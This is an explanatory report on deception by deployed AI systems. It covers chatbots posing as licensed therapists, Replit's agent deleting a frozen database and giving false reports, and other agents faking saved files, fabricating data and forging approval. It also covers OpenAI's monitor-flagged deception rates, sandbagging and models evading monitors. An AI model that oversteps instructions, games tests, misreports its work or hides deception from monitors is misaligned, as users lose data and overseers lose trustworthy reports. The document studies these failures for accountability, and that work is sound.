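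For users who did want treatment, little about the conversation was fictional, since their symptoms were real and so were the licensing authorities that the bot offered as a check. The bot in 404 Media's example also promised that everything would be "completely confidential", but users' messages go to the company, and according to the complaint, both companies' terms allowed them to use such messages for training and advertising. Both companies also claimed to prohibit characters that purport to give medical advice, the complaint noted, which makes it harder to defend the therapists as harmless fiction.

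### What the law requires

American states have begun to regulate both kinds of claim. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, requires operators to give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, so it would not have covered Cursor's Sam.

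This law probably would not have protected someone like Bue. An operator could argue that a reasonable person would have seen the "AI" label, or that the text at the top of the chat was the required notice. A court might decide that a line that scrolls out of sight is not conspicuous. Even then, the law requires the operator to give notice but does not expressly forbid the bot to contradict it. Horwitz reports that New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, so a thousand-word chat could end before the second notice.

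National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes a September 2026 law that replaces SB 243's duties towards minors with much more detailed ones, including risk assessments and periodic reminders that the user is talking to an AI. Operators may extend these protections to everyone, but adults with dementia are not entitled to them.

The rules on claiming a licence are stricter. The California Legislature's *Health care professions* (2025), or AB 489, prohibits any term or phrase in an AI system's advertising or functionality that implies that a licensed human is providing its care or advice. Each use is a separate violation. The law has no "reasonable person" condition like the one in SB 243, and the state's licensing boards can seek an injunction against a company that develops or deploys the system. Under this wording, a company would find it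 difficult to defend a bot that gave a depressed user the licence number LP94372, though it could argue that an obviously fictional doctor implies nothing about real care.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A bill that passed the New York Senate in May 2026 would address the role-play defence more directly, because operators could not escape liability by telling users they are talking to a chatbot. The bill was then awaiting action in the Assembly.

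In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State invokes an older law to accuse Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, of practising medicine without a licence. According to the complaint, an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie claimed to have trained in London and to hold a British registration. When he asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave an invalid licence number.

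These are allegations, and the investigator, like the 404 Media reporter, knew he was talking to a chatbot. That may not matter under the state's Medical Practice Act, which prohibits holding oneself out as a doctor. Moffatt had to prove that he reasonably relied on Air Canada's chatbot, but the state can obtain an injunction without showing that anyone was hurt, so what users could reasonably believe may be irrelevant. Character Technologies might do better to argue that a fictional doctor is not holding itself out as anything. The case was still pending on 18 August 2026, according to *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026).

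Removing Emilie would achieve very little, since the site has more than 18 million characters, according to the complaint. The problem extends beyond Character.AI. A month after the state sued, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI had given a reporter false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. Where a site had no suitable doctor, the reporter created one by typing in a description.

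## Replit's coding agent deletes a database and misreports it

An agent can change files and databases, so its user needs an accurate account of what it has done. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database that its user had told it to leave alone, then wrongly told him that he could not get the data back.

Replit runs an online service where people build apps by describing what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies. Lemkin, who doesn't write code, was building a service to match company founders with executives, and he posted about it on X almost every day. Those posts and a statement by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, are the main record of what happened. Lemkin's screenshots show many of the agent's messages but not a complete log of its commands.

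### Nine days in July

Replit's agent began fabricating reports and user data days before it deleted the database, according to two accounts that follow Lemkin's posts by date: Rebholz's *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (2025) and TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Retellings often merge separate events. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), for example, describes an agent that deleted the database and then fabricated the reports and user data to hide the deletion.

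| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 July | Lemkin starts building the app. |
| 13 July | The agent adds fictional people to the database and overwrites the database without asking. |
| 16 July | The agent admits that it made up test results. |
| 17 July | Lemkin complains that the agent has been "lying and being deceptive all day". |
| 18 July | The production database is empty. The agent admits deleting it and tells Lemkin that he cannot restore it. He tries anyway, and it works. |
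| 20 July | Masad confirms that the agent deleted the data. |

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) dates some of these posts a day later, probably because of time zones.

The deleted database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. A separate figure of 4,000 comes from a video in which Lemkin described a database full of fictional people. The Register lists the fictional data among the agent's other errors. It is unlikely to have been a cover for the deletion, since fictional people were already appearing five days earlier.

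Lemkin also said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The Register reports this remark after the story of the fictional people, while SaaStr connects the warnings to the freeze on changes. Both accounts use Lemkin's own count.

One exaggeration came from the agent, which confessed to having "destroyed months of work" although Lemkin had started the app only eight days earlier. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the confession and repeats the figure as fact. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports a loss of around 100 hours' work. Even that may be too high, because Lemkin had spent roughly 100 hours on the whole project and he got the data back. He clarified that the records were real but the app was only a demo.

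### Disobedience and damage

The agent disobeyed an instruction, caused damage and gave false reports. These are separate failures, and any of them can happen without the others.

Lemkin's directions to the agent, kept in a file called replit.md, included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Lemkin called this a code freeze. Companies with professional developers usually enforce a freeze by technical means, such as a system that rejects new changes. Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction, and SaaStr says it was impossible to enforce a real one on Replit at the time. A day or two after the deletion, Lemkin wrote that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds. He doesn't seem to have lost any data that time.

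Replit had set up its service so that the app used the same database for testing as for its real records, which Lemkin hadn't realised. If the agent had ignored the same instruction while working on a separate test copy, he would have kept his records.

The cause of the deletion is less clear than most retellings suggest. In its confession, the agent said it "panicked" when the database appeared empty and ran a command called db:push without permission. It said it had thought this was safe because another tool, Drizzle, had reported "No changes detected". But if the database was already empty, this command did not empty it. Drizzle keeps a database's structure in line with the app's code, so its message would normally mean the command had nothing to change. An earlier command may have deleted the records, or a faulty query may have made the database look empty. The agent may also have got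 the order of events wrong.

Masad's statement confirms that the agent deleted the data but doesn't explain how. According to NDTV, he promised a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". Press coverage over the following week described Replit's fixes but reported no findings from the postmortem. Until someone publishes the log, panic is only the agent's own explanation for the deletion. When Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of its mistake, it answered 95 out of 100, but that rating doesn't explain the deletion either.

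### Which reports did the agent have evidence against?

It is hard to judge whether the fictional people were a deception, because developers often fill an unfinished app with invented records to test it, and this misleads nobody who knows about it. The agent had generated these people, so it had the information that they were not real. It is unclear whether it described them to Lemkin as real or just left them where he would assume so. Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* adds that the agent built a parallel, fake algorithm that made the app appear to work, which is harder to explain as ordinary test data.

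The test results are the worst of the false reports. A unit test is a short program that checks whether one part of an app gives the right answer. For example, a test might check that Lemkin's app pairs a founder with a suitable executive. If the agent wrote the correct pairing into the test instead of taking it from the app, the test would pass even if the matching feature were broken. According to Rebholz, the agent admitted to something similar, using hardcoded data (values typed into the program) in place of the real data the test needed. The agent also reported that nearly all of the app's systems were working, which heise online describes as false.

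If the agent typed those values in, its own code contradicted any report that the feature had passed. Such a report would be less excusable than o3's imaginary code runs, since o3 had no way to run a test and Replit's agent did. The exact wording of the reports isn't public, and part of the case depends on the agent's admission, but a programmer can find hardcoded values by reading the code.

When Lemkin came back to an empty database on 18 July, the agent's first explanation was that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". A timestamped log would show whether the agent had already run the destructive command in that conversation. If so, this message is the closest thing in the record to an attempt to hide the deletion; otherwise, it was a reasonable guess.

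The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, did not cover databases. It did, and Replit's public guide already made this clear, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. But Masad explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The agent was probably guessing on this point, and it should have told Lemkin to check with Replit.

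The agent also said it had "destroyed all database versions", but it had not, since the rollback worked. It didn't need documentation to get this right, because the claim was about its own actions. Its record of commands presumably contained no such step, in which case it overstated the damage it had done.

Neither part makes much sense as a cover-up. The agent had already admitted the deletion, and an agent trying to hide its mistake would have done better to restore the data quietly. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) leaves open whether the agent made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options. The second explanation fits the missing documentation better.

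Lemkin's own account has also changed over time. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he quotes what he calls the exact message he received, in which the agent says it panicked "and deleted everything". The messages that 80 Level quotes from his screenshots are worded differently and name a specific command. The screenshots are the better record because they date from the time of the incident.

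### What Replit changed

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database, which the agent works on, from the production database, which holds an app's real data. This is the strongest of the changes because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. Replit's later documentation tells users that the agent cannot modify the production database. But if the agent deletes a table from the development database, Replit makes the same change to the production database when the user next publishes the app.

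Replit also began work on a planning mode, which lets users discuss an app with the agent while preventing it from changing anything. This helps users who want to talk to the agent during a freeze, but SaaStr doubts that it counts as enforcing the freeze.

To address the false reports, Replit gave the agent access to the company's documentation on backups and rollback. SaaStr presents this as a direct answer to the deception. The documentation should help with the claim about rollback, where the agent lacked information. It would do little about the tests, because an agent that has typed in the expected answer already has the information to report that the test is worthless.

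### Saved files and a forged approval

Similar reports about other companies' agents continued after Replit's changes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list several from between October 2025 and March 2026. Each entry summarizes a post on X in a sentence or two, so these cases are less well documented publicly than Lemkin's.

In one, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 told its user that it had saved some files to disk. The user asked it twice to verify this, and it said again that it had. But the material existed only in the conversation. Agents can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. When that happened here, the user lost the data.

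If the entry is accurate, this is a very clear false report. Saving a file requires a tool call, and the agent's record would have contained none. The agent could also have checked easily by trying to open the files. The user sensibly asked for verification, but the agent answered without checking, as ChatGPT apparently did when Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real.

Another agent, CofounderGPT, repeatedly told its user that it had fixed a fault in a dashboard of business figures. It had not, and it then made up data so that the fix appeared to work. The agent later said it did this "so you'd stop being angry". That explanation may be no more reliable than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked, but the user could establish that the numbers were false without relying on it.

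In the third case, Claude was working on a website when it wrote itself a message that approved some questionable items and ended "Please deploy". It then put the site live, deleting files in the process. When the user objected, Claude claimed that the approval had come from the user.

A model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing who wrote each part. It sometimes continues past the end of its own reply and writes what the user might say next. If the software then stored Claude's invented message as the user's, Claude may have had no evidence against its later claim, which would make the claim false but not deceptive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list the case as misalignment and not as strategic deception, which seems right on this evidence. The invented message still harmed the user much as a forgery would, because anyone reading the conversation afterwards would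 conclude that the user had approved the deletion.

Agents can also do serious damage without misreporting it. In 2026, lifeof_jer's post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* described how Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's production database and its backups in 9 seconds. When asked, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. lifeof_jer complains about the deletion and about the companies whose products allowed it, but doesn't accuse the agent of lying in the opening of the post. The agent's accurate confession at least helped the company understand what it had to deal with.

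### Why false reports matter more for agents

Users can read an entire email written by a chatbot before sending it, but an agent that builds an app gives them a large amount of code, a database and a short report on the work. Few users will read all the code, and Lemkin could not have, so they use the report to decide what to inspect.

Suppose an agent completes 20 tasks, one of them incorrectly, and the user has time to check 5. If the agent reports which task gave it trouble, the user will check that one first and find the fault. If it reports that all 20 are working, the user has to pick 5 at random, with a one in four chance of including the broken one. If the user misses it, the agent may build further work on it.

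After building several more apps with agents, Lemkin wrote in SaaStr's guide that he had wasted "countless hours" because he believed an agent when it told him that features were "working perfectly". He now advises people to test everything themselves and to expect this to take 60% of the time they spend on an app. That is sensible, but the testing uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

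A report that is too pessimistic can also do harm by persuading the user to stop looking for a solution. Lemkin's data was recoverable, and SaaStr acknowledges that the agent's answer nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claims about the database.

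## How often deployed models deceive users

Nobody knows how often deployed models deceive their users. The known cases became public because someone noticed a falsehood and reported it, so they reveal little about how many answers were honest or how many falsehoods nobody noticed. Three kinds of measurement help. Developers run software over samples of conversations and report the share it flags. Researchers collect complaints that users post online. Journalists put questions to chatbots and check the answers. The results range from under 2% to 45%, mainly because the measurements count different things.

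### What OpenAI's monitors flag

OpenAI can estimate how often its models deceive users in ordinary use because it can read their full reasoning traces, which outsiders cannot. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a reply that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". OpenAI ran a monitor, a separate program that checks each reasoning trace for signs of deception, on a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that o3 sometimes fabricated prior experiences, which makes the users' reports of phone calls and private chats more believable.

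Shaffer Shane and colleagues list a case in which a trace exposed a deceptive reply. Google's Gemini mentioned that a user had worked with Alembic, a software tool. When the user asked about this, Gemini claimed that it was just a logical inference. The reply alone would have looked like a lucky guess, but according to the trace, Gemini had taken the fact from stored information about the user and planned to hide where it came from.

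A monitor is much less useful when the model doesn't admit in its reasoning trace that it is making something up. Suppose a model cites a gardening trial that never took place. The monitor has clear evidence if the trace includes "I can't find a study, so I'll give a plausible one", but it may find nothing wrong if the model describes the trial as real there too, because the reply then matches the reasoning. These rates could therefore leave out many invented sources.

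The rates also leave out models that don't write a reasoning trace. At launch, GPT-5 sent most questions to a faster model and only the harder ones to the reasoning model, so the 2.1% doesn't cover most of what ChatGPT's users read. It also wouldn't cover GPT-4o, which invented the summary of Patel's article. OpenAI acknowledges that models without a trace may have similar problems and are much harder to study.

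OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December with GPT-5.2, adds two more models.

| Model | Responses flagged as deceptive | Conversations used |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 4.8% | A set representative of real use |
| GPT-5 (reasoning model) | about 2.1% | The same set |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 7.7% | Traffic from a test before GPT-5.2's release |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.6% | The same test |

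GPT-5.1, the newer model, had a deception rate more than three times GPT-5's. Comparisons are most reliable between models in the same test, because the questions people ask and OpenAI's monitor may have changed between August and December.

Each rate also combines serious and trivial behaviour. The December card's categories include false reports about tools, invented facts and citations, claims to be working in the background, and answers that sound more confident than the reasoning behind them. In one category, GPT-5 did worse than o3 because it more often decided not to cite sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI points out that in many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite. Most users would consider this less serious than an invented phone call.

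A model can also improve in ordinary use while getting worse in a particular situation. OpenAI asked its models questions about images after removing the images. When the prompt strictly specified the form of the answer, such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2 answered anyway 88.8% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 34.3% of the time. With looser instructions, the figures were 54% and 34.1%. Yet GPT-5.2 had the lower rate of deception in real traffic, presumably because few people ask about an image that isn't there. Someone whose work often involves missing files could be deceived much more often than the 1.6% suggests.

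*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, by the outside group Apollo Research, finds that GPT-5 acted deceptively about half as often as o3 on average across 24 artificial test environments. This supports the direction of OpenAI's result for these two models but not the exact rates, because the environments were not samples of real use. GPT-5 also showed awareness that it was in an alignment test in 14% of samples, and Apollo could not rule out that it behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

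### From a flagged rate to a number of cases

A monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's answers. At that rate, a hypothetical 10 million answers a week from a reasoning model would include 210,000 flagged ones. Someone who reads 50 answers a week would see about one flagged answer.

Some flags will be wrong, and the monitor will miss some deceptive answers. OpenAI tested its monitor on an internal collection of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations and estimated a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Recall is the share of deceptive conversations that the monitor catches. If both figures hold for the 10 million answers, the calculation has three steps:

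1. Of the 210,000 flags, 81% are correct. That makes 170,100 deceptive answers and 39,900 false alarms.
2. The monitor catches only 84% of deceptive answers, so the total is 170,100 divided by 0.84, or 202,500.
3. This is about 2.0% of all answers, very close to the 2.1% that the monitor flagged, because the false alarms and the missed cases nearly cancel out.

But the first step is doubtful, because precision depends on how common deception is in the conversations, and a collection built to test a monitor probably contains much more of it than ordinary traffic does. When about 98 of every 100 answers are honest, even a small error rate on honest answers produces many false alarms. The 39,900 false alarms above come from wrongly flagging only about 0.4% of the honest answers. The next table shows what happens if that share is higher and recall stays at 84%.

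| Honest answers wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct | Deceptive answers a week |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.4% | 81% | 202,500 |
| 1% | 53% | about 133,000 |
| 2% | 5% | about 12,000 |

Every row has the same 210,000 flags. Here, 19 out of 20 flags would be false, even though the monitor wrongly flags only 2% of honest answers.

False alarms can make a new model's improvement look smaller than it is. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers from both models, the true rates would be about 3.4% for o3 and 0.12% for GPT-5, a much larger improvement than in the published rates.

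OpenAI could settle much of this by having people read a random sample of flagged answers from real traffic and publishing the share that were deceptive. Finding the deceptive answers that the monitor missed would take far more work. In the first row of the table, it misses 32,400 among the roughly 9.8 million answers it doesn't flag, so a reviewer would have to read about 300 of those to find one.

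### The 2026 figures

In March 2026, OpenAI tried estimating these rates from old conversations instead of live traffic. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how the company took past conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply. Software then labelled the new replies. This method lets OpenAI look for problems before releasing the model, but it can't fully recreate the original circumstances, and people's questions change over time.

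OpenAI's method replaces only the last reply in a conversation, so it also can't measure how often a new model would start a false story and keep it going. Grok did this over many exchanges with its story about a review queue for Grokipedia. In OpenAI's test, an older model wrote all the earlier replies, so the test can show whether the new model would continue a false story the older model had started.

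OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports higher rates for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in some categories and lower rates in others. Invented facts appeared to increase, though OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details caused false alarms. That seems plausible, since a correct statement about a person could look invented once the software has altered their name. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.4's estimated rates differed from its rates in real traffic, even though the conversations came from the same source. The method is therefore better at detecting a large change than at measuring a small rate.

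Both cards present deception by category, so they don't offer a simple successor to GPT-5.2's 1.6%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives more precise figures for a different use, coding. OpenAI had Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step of 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 1 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 for Sol (0.135%).

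These are not deception rates, because level 3 covers any action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. An agent could delete stored data without asking, for example, and report it accurately. Some deception also falls into the lower levels, where OpenAI's examples include overstating confidence and overclaiming success. Astra received a level 1 or 2 flag on 13.62% of tasks and Sol on 19.46%, but those flags also cover problems other than deception.

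The lower levels matter a great deal to someone who relies on an agent's report of its work. Lemkin, for example, wasted many hours because of false claims that features worked. The figures come from OpenAI's own engineering work, though, and customers give agents different tasks.

A low rate is also becoming harder to interpret. According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning traces are less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test on 9.6% of the Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but the remaining tasks could include some where a model suspected a test and didn't write it down.

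There is already evidence that a model's reasoning trace can look innocent when its answer is not. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to GPT-5.2's system card about tests for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In some cases, the model clearly rejected a hint in its trace but still became more likely to choose a wrong answer. A person reading the trace would probably have missed this.

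The drop in Astra's serious flags is probably real, because the two models faced the same tasks and the difference is large. OpenAI also reports that Astra did better than Sol in separate tests of false reports about coding and searches. But if future traces reveal less, a falling rate might only mean that monitors are catching a smaller share of the deception. Developers should publish the monitor's recall for each new model alongside the rate.

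### Wrong answers are more common than flagged deception

People discussing o3's honesty often cite a much higher number, the 33% hallucination rate that OpenAI reported when it released the model. That rate comes from PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. PersonQA tests factual accuracy, so the result doesn't mean that o3 deceived a third of its users.

GPT-5's reasoning model, the successor to o3, still often answered difficult questions incorrectly when it had no web access. On SimpleQA, a test with short factual answers, its hallucination rate was 40%, compared with 46% for o3. The difference was much larger on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, where both models could search the web. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card, shows that 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major false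 claim, compared with 4.8% of GPT-5's.

The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive because of suspicious reasoning. The figure for GPT-5's factual errors is coincidentally also 4.8%, so it helps to check which one an article is quoting.

o3's two figures suggest that it made serious errors more than four times as often as the monitor flagged it for deception. The samples may not have been identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of o3's errors came without an obvious sign in the trace. These may have been honest mistakes or deceptions that the monitor missed.

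The error rates are also uncertain because another language model did the grading, and human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did, so its accuracy may be higher than 75%.

Later models improved further on some topics. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was below 1% in five areas, including law and finance, when it could search the web. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which people had reported factual errors by earlier models, and Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult, so the results are useful for comparing the two models but would overstate how often Astra is wrong in general.

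### Counting incidents on X

Public reports cover many companies' products and don't depend on a developer's willingness to publish. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched X for incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers don't want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. Their method had four stages:

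1. **Collection.** They searched for posts that mentioned AI, included a term for scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and contained an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. **Screening.** A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep borderline posts, and 183,420 remained.
3. **Scoring.** Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts and their images and scored each out of 9. Its instructions were to be conservative and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. A total of 895 posts scored 5 or more.
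4. **Removing duplicates.** The team grouped posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

A score of 5 requires clear evidence and means that scheming or related behaviour is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary one. The evidence can still be partial, the behaviour minor or the post's credibility somewhat doubtful. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Opus agreed with their combined scores slightly more than they agreed with each other. This supports the scoring but doesn't establish that the posts are true, since a convincing fake could fool both the experts and Opus.

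The total depends heavily on the cut-off score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum for inclusion. A minimum of 6 would have left 182 incidents. Only one incident scored an 8, and none scored a 9.

Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives about 0.4%, but this is not a rate of deception, because the larger number counts posts that a language model flagged as suspicious, not conversations with chatbots. It leaves out the millions of people who got honest answers and posted nothing. A looser first screen would have let through more jokes and complaints, lowering the percentage without any change in the models' behaviour.

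Many of the 698 incidents also don't involve deceiving a user. In the one that scored 8, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular software library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. This was alarming, but the agent did it in public. Other incidents are clear deceptions. For example, an agent running on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to start Claude Opus as its user had requested, then pretended to be Opus for 7 hours.

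However, the count misses most of the deception that an ordinary user would care about. It covers only one social network, and only posts with an image or a chat link. The scoring model might also classify an invented citation as an ordinary error and score it below 5. The 698 incidents show that these behaviours occur outside laboratories, but can't be used to estimate how common the behaviours are.

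### Why the count rose

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with posts that passed the first screen, which rose 1.7-fold, from about 31,000 to 53,000. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The increase in incidents was too large to be a random fluctuation, and a rise in general talk about AI misbehaving can't easily explain all of it.

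There are three main explanations:

- **More use.** If people gave agents three times as many tasks, incidents would roughly triple even if the agents behaved exactly as before.
- **More reporting.** Users may have become more likely to post a screenshot when something went wrong, or better at including the evidence that earns a 5.
- **Worse behaviour.** Newer models may misbehave more often per task, perhaps because people trust them with longer jobs and more access.

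The comparison with other posts only partly addresses the second explanation, because it accounts for more discussion but not for better evidence. If more users attached full screenshots instead of posting vague complaints, the number of posts scoring 5 could rise even if the total stayed the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that better reporting and greater use of agents could both be involved.

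Increased use seems likely to explain a good part of the rise, but we can't calculate how much without knowing how many tasks agents performed. After adjusting for the 1.7-fold growth in discussion, the remaining increase is a little under threefold, which growing use alone could produce. OpenAI's lower rates for some newer models are compatible with this explanation. If a model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises fivefold.

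The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued counting incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded more than 300 in July 2026 and more than 1,600 for the year by late August. July's total is close to the 319 from February and March. If the method stayed the same, the rapid winter growth did not continue into the summer. Models may have improved enough to offset growing use, or people may have stopped posting about agents' false reports because they no longer find them surprising.

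### Checking the sources

Monitoring chatbots and collecting complaints don't involve opening the sources that chatbots cite. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists check AI assistants' answers to news questions. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and about a third had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions.

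This is by far the highest of the three kinds of estimate, but it doesn't conflict with the low rates from monitors. Journalists count any link that doesn't support the claim, whatever the model's reasoning, while a monitor flags an answer only if something in the reasoning trace suggests deception. An assistant could therefore attach the wrong link to every answer without being flagged, as long as its traces treated the links as correct.

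The 45% is not a deception rate either, because some of the issues were ordinary mistakes, and an answer with no source may be unhelpful without being false. News questions are also unusually hard because the facts change quickly, so users face less risk when they ask about something simple and settled, such as how to boil an egg. The assistants have also changed since 2025, so the figure describes older versions.

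Still, the journalists' approach is closest to what users experience, since users see the answer and its links but usually not the full trace. Their finding that about a third of answers had serious sourcing problems is somewhat out of date, but it is a more useful warning than a monitor's 1.6% for someone deciding whether to trust a citation.

False claims about a model's own actions would be easier to count than either of these. A developer could take a random sample of conversations, find every reply in which the model claims to have searched the web, run code or opened a file, and check the log of tool calls to see what share of those claims have no matching action. This method doesn't need a reasoning trace, and an outside auditor with access to the logs could repeat the count. It would cover the false claims by o3 that it had used a laptop, by ChatGPT that it had read essays, and by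 Claude that it had saved files.

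## Why models invent sources, and whether this is lying

A log can show that a model never ran the search it claimed to have run, but not why it made the claim. The four main explanations concern how developers score models, how they reward them in training, how much of its earlier reasoning a model can see, and what it has learned from human writing. More than one can be true at once. Which ones apply also affects whether a falsehood counts as a lie, because a model that is guessing about its own past differs from one that has just written down a plan to make something up.

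### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, a student who doesn't know the answer should guess.

If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. So guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero.

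A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The model is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than declining if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering is better only if p is greater than t.

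Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. The penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and answering earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but that is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −1.8 |
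| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Declining scores 0 in every row, so without a penalty a model should guess even when it is probably wrong.

This result is about tests, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the habit of guessing carries over to chatbots answering customers because developers use test scores to choose between models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented information.

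In a later version of the work, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and three other leading models 4,326 factual questions, with and without a simple safeguard. The safeguard had the model answer twice, compare the answers and decline if they disagreed. With it, GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42%, and the reported scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. Most users would prefer the version with the safeguard, but it would rank lower on any leaderboard that counts only right answers.

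Developers can resist this incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it is slightly less accurate than the older o4-mini on the same set of questions. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, while o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI when they did this research, and an explanation that blames the whole industry's tests is convenient for any one company. The algebra is correct regardless, but it doesn't show how much test scores influenced any particular model.

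Studies of training provide more direct evidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding a model only for right answers often makes it give more wrong answers in other subjects and judge its own confidence less accurately. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested models on unsolvable maths problems, such as ones that left out necessary information. Standard training of this kind could cut the rate at which a model declined to answer these problems by more than 80%. Making one in ten training problems unsolvable largely reversed the effect, which suggests that the models had stopped declining to answer because training had never rewarded it.

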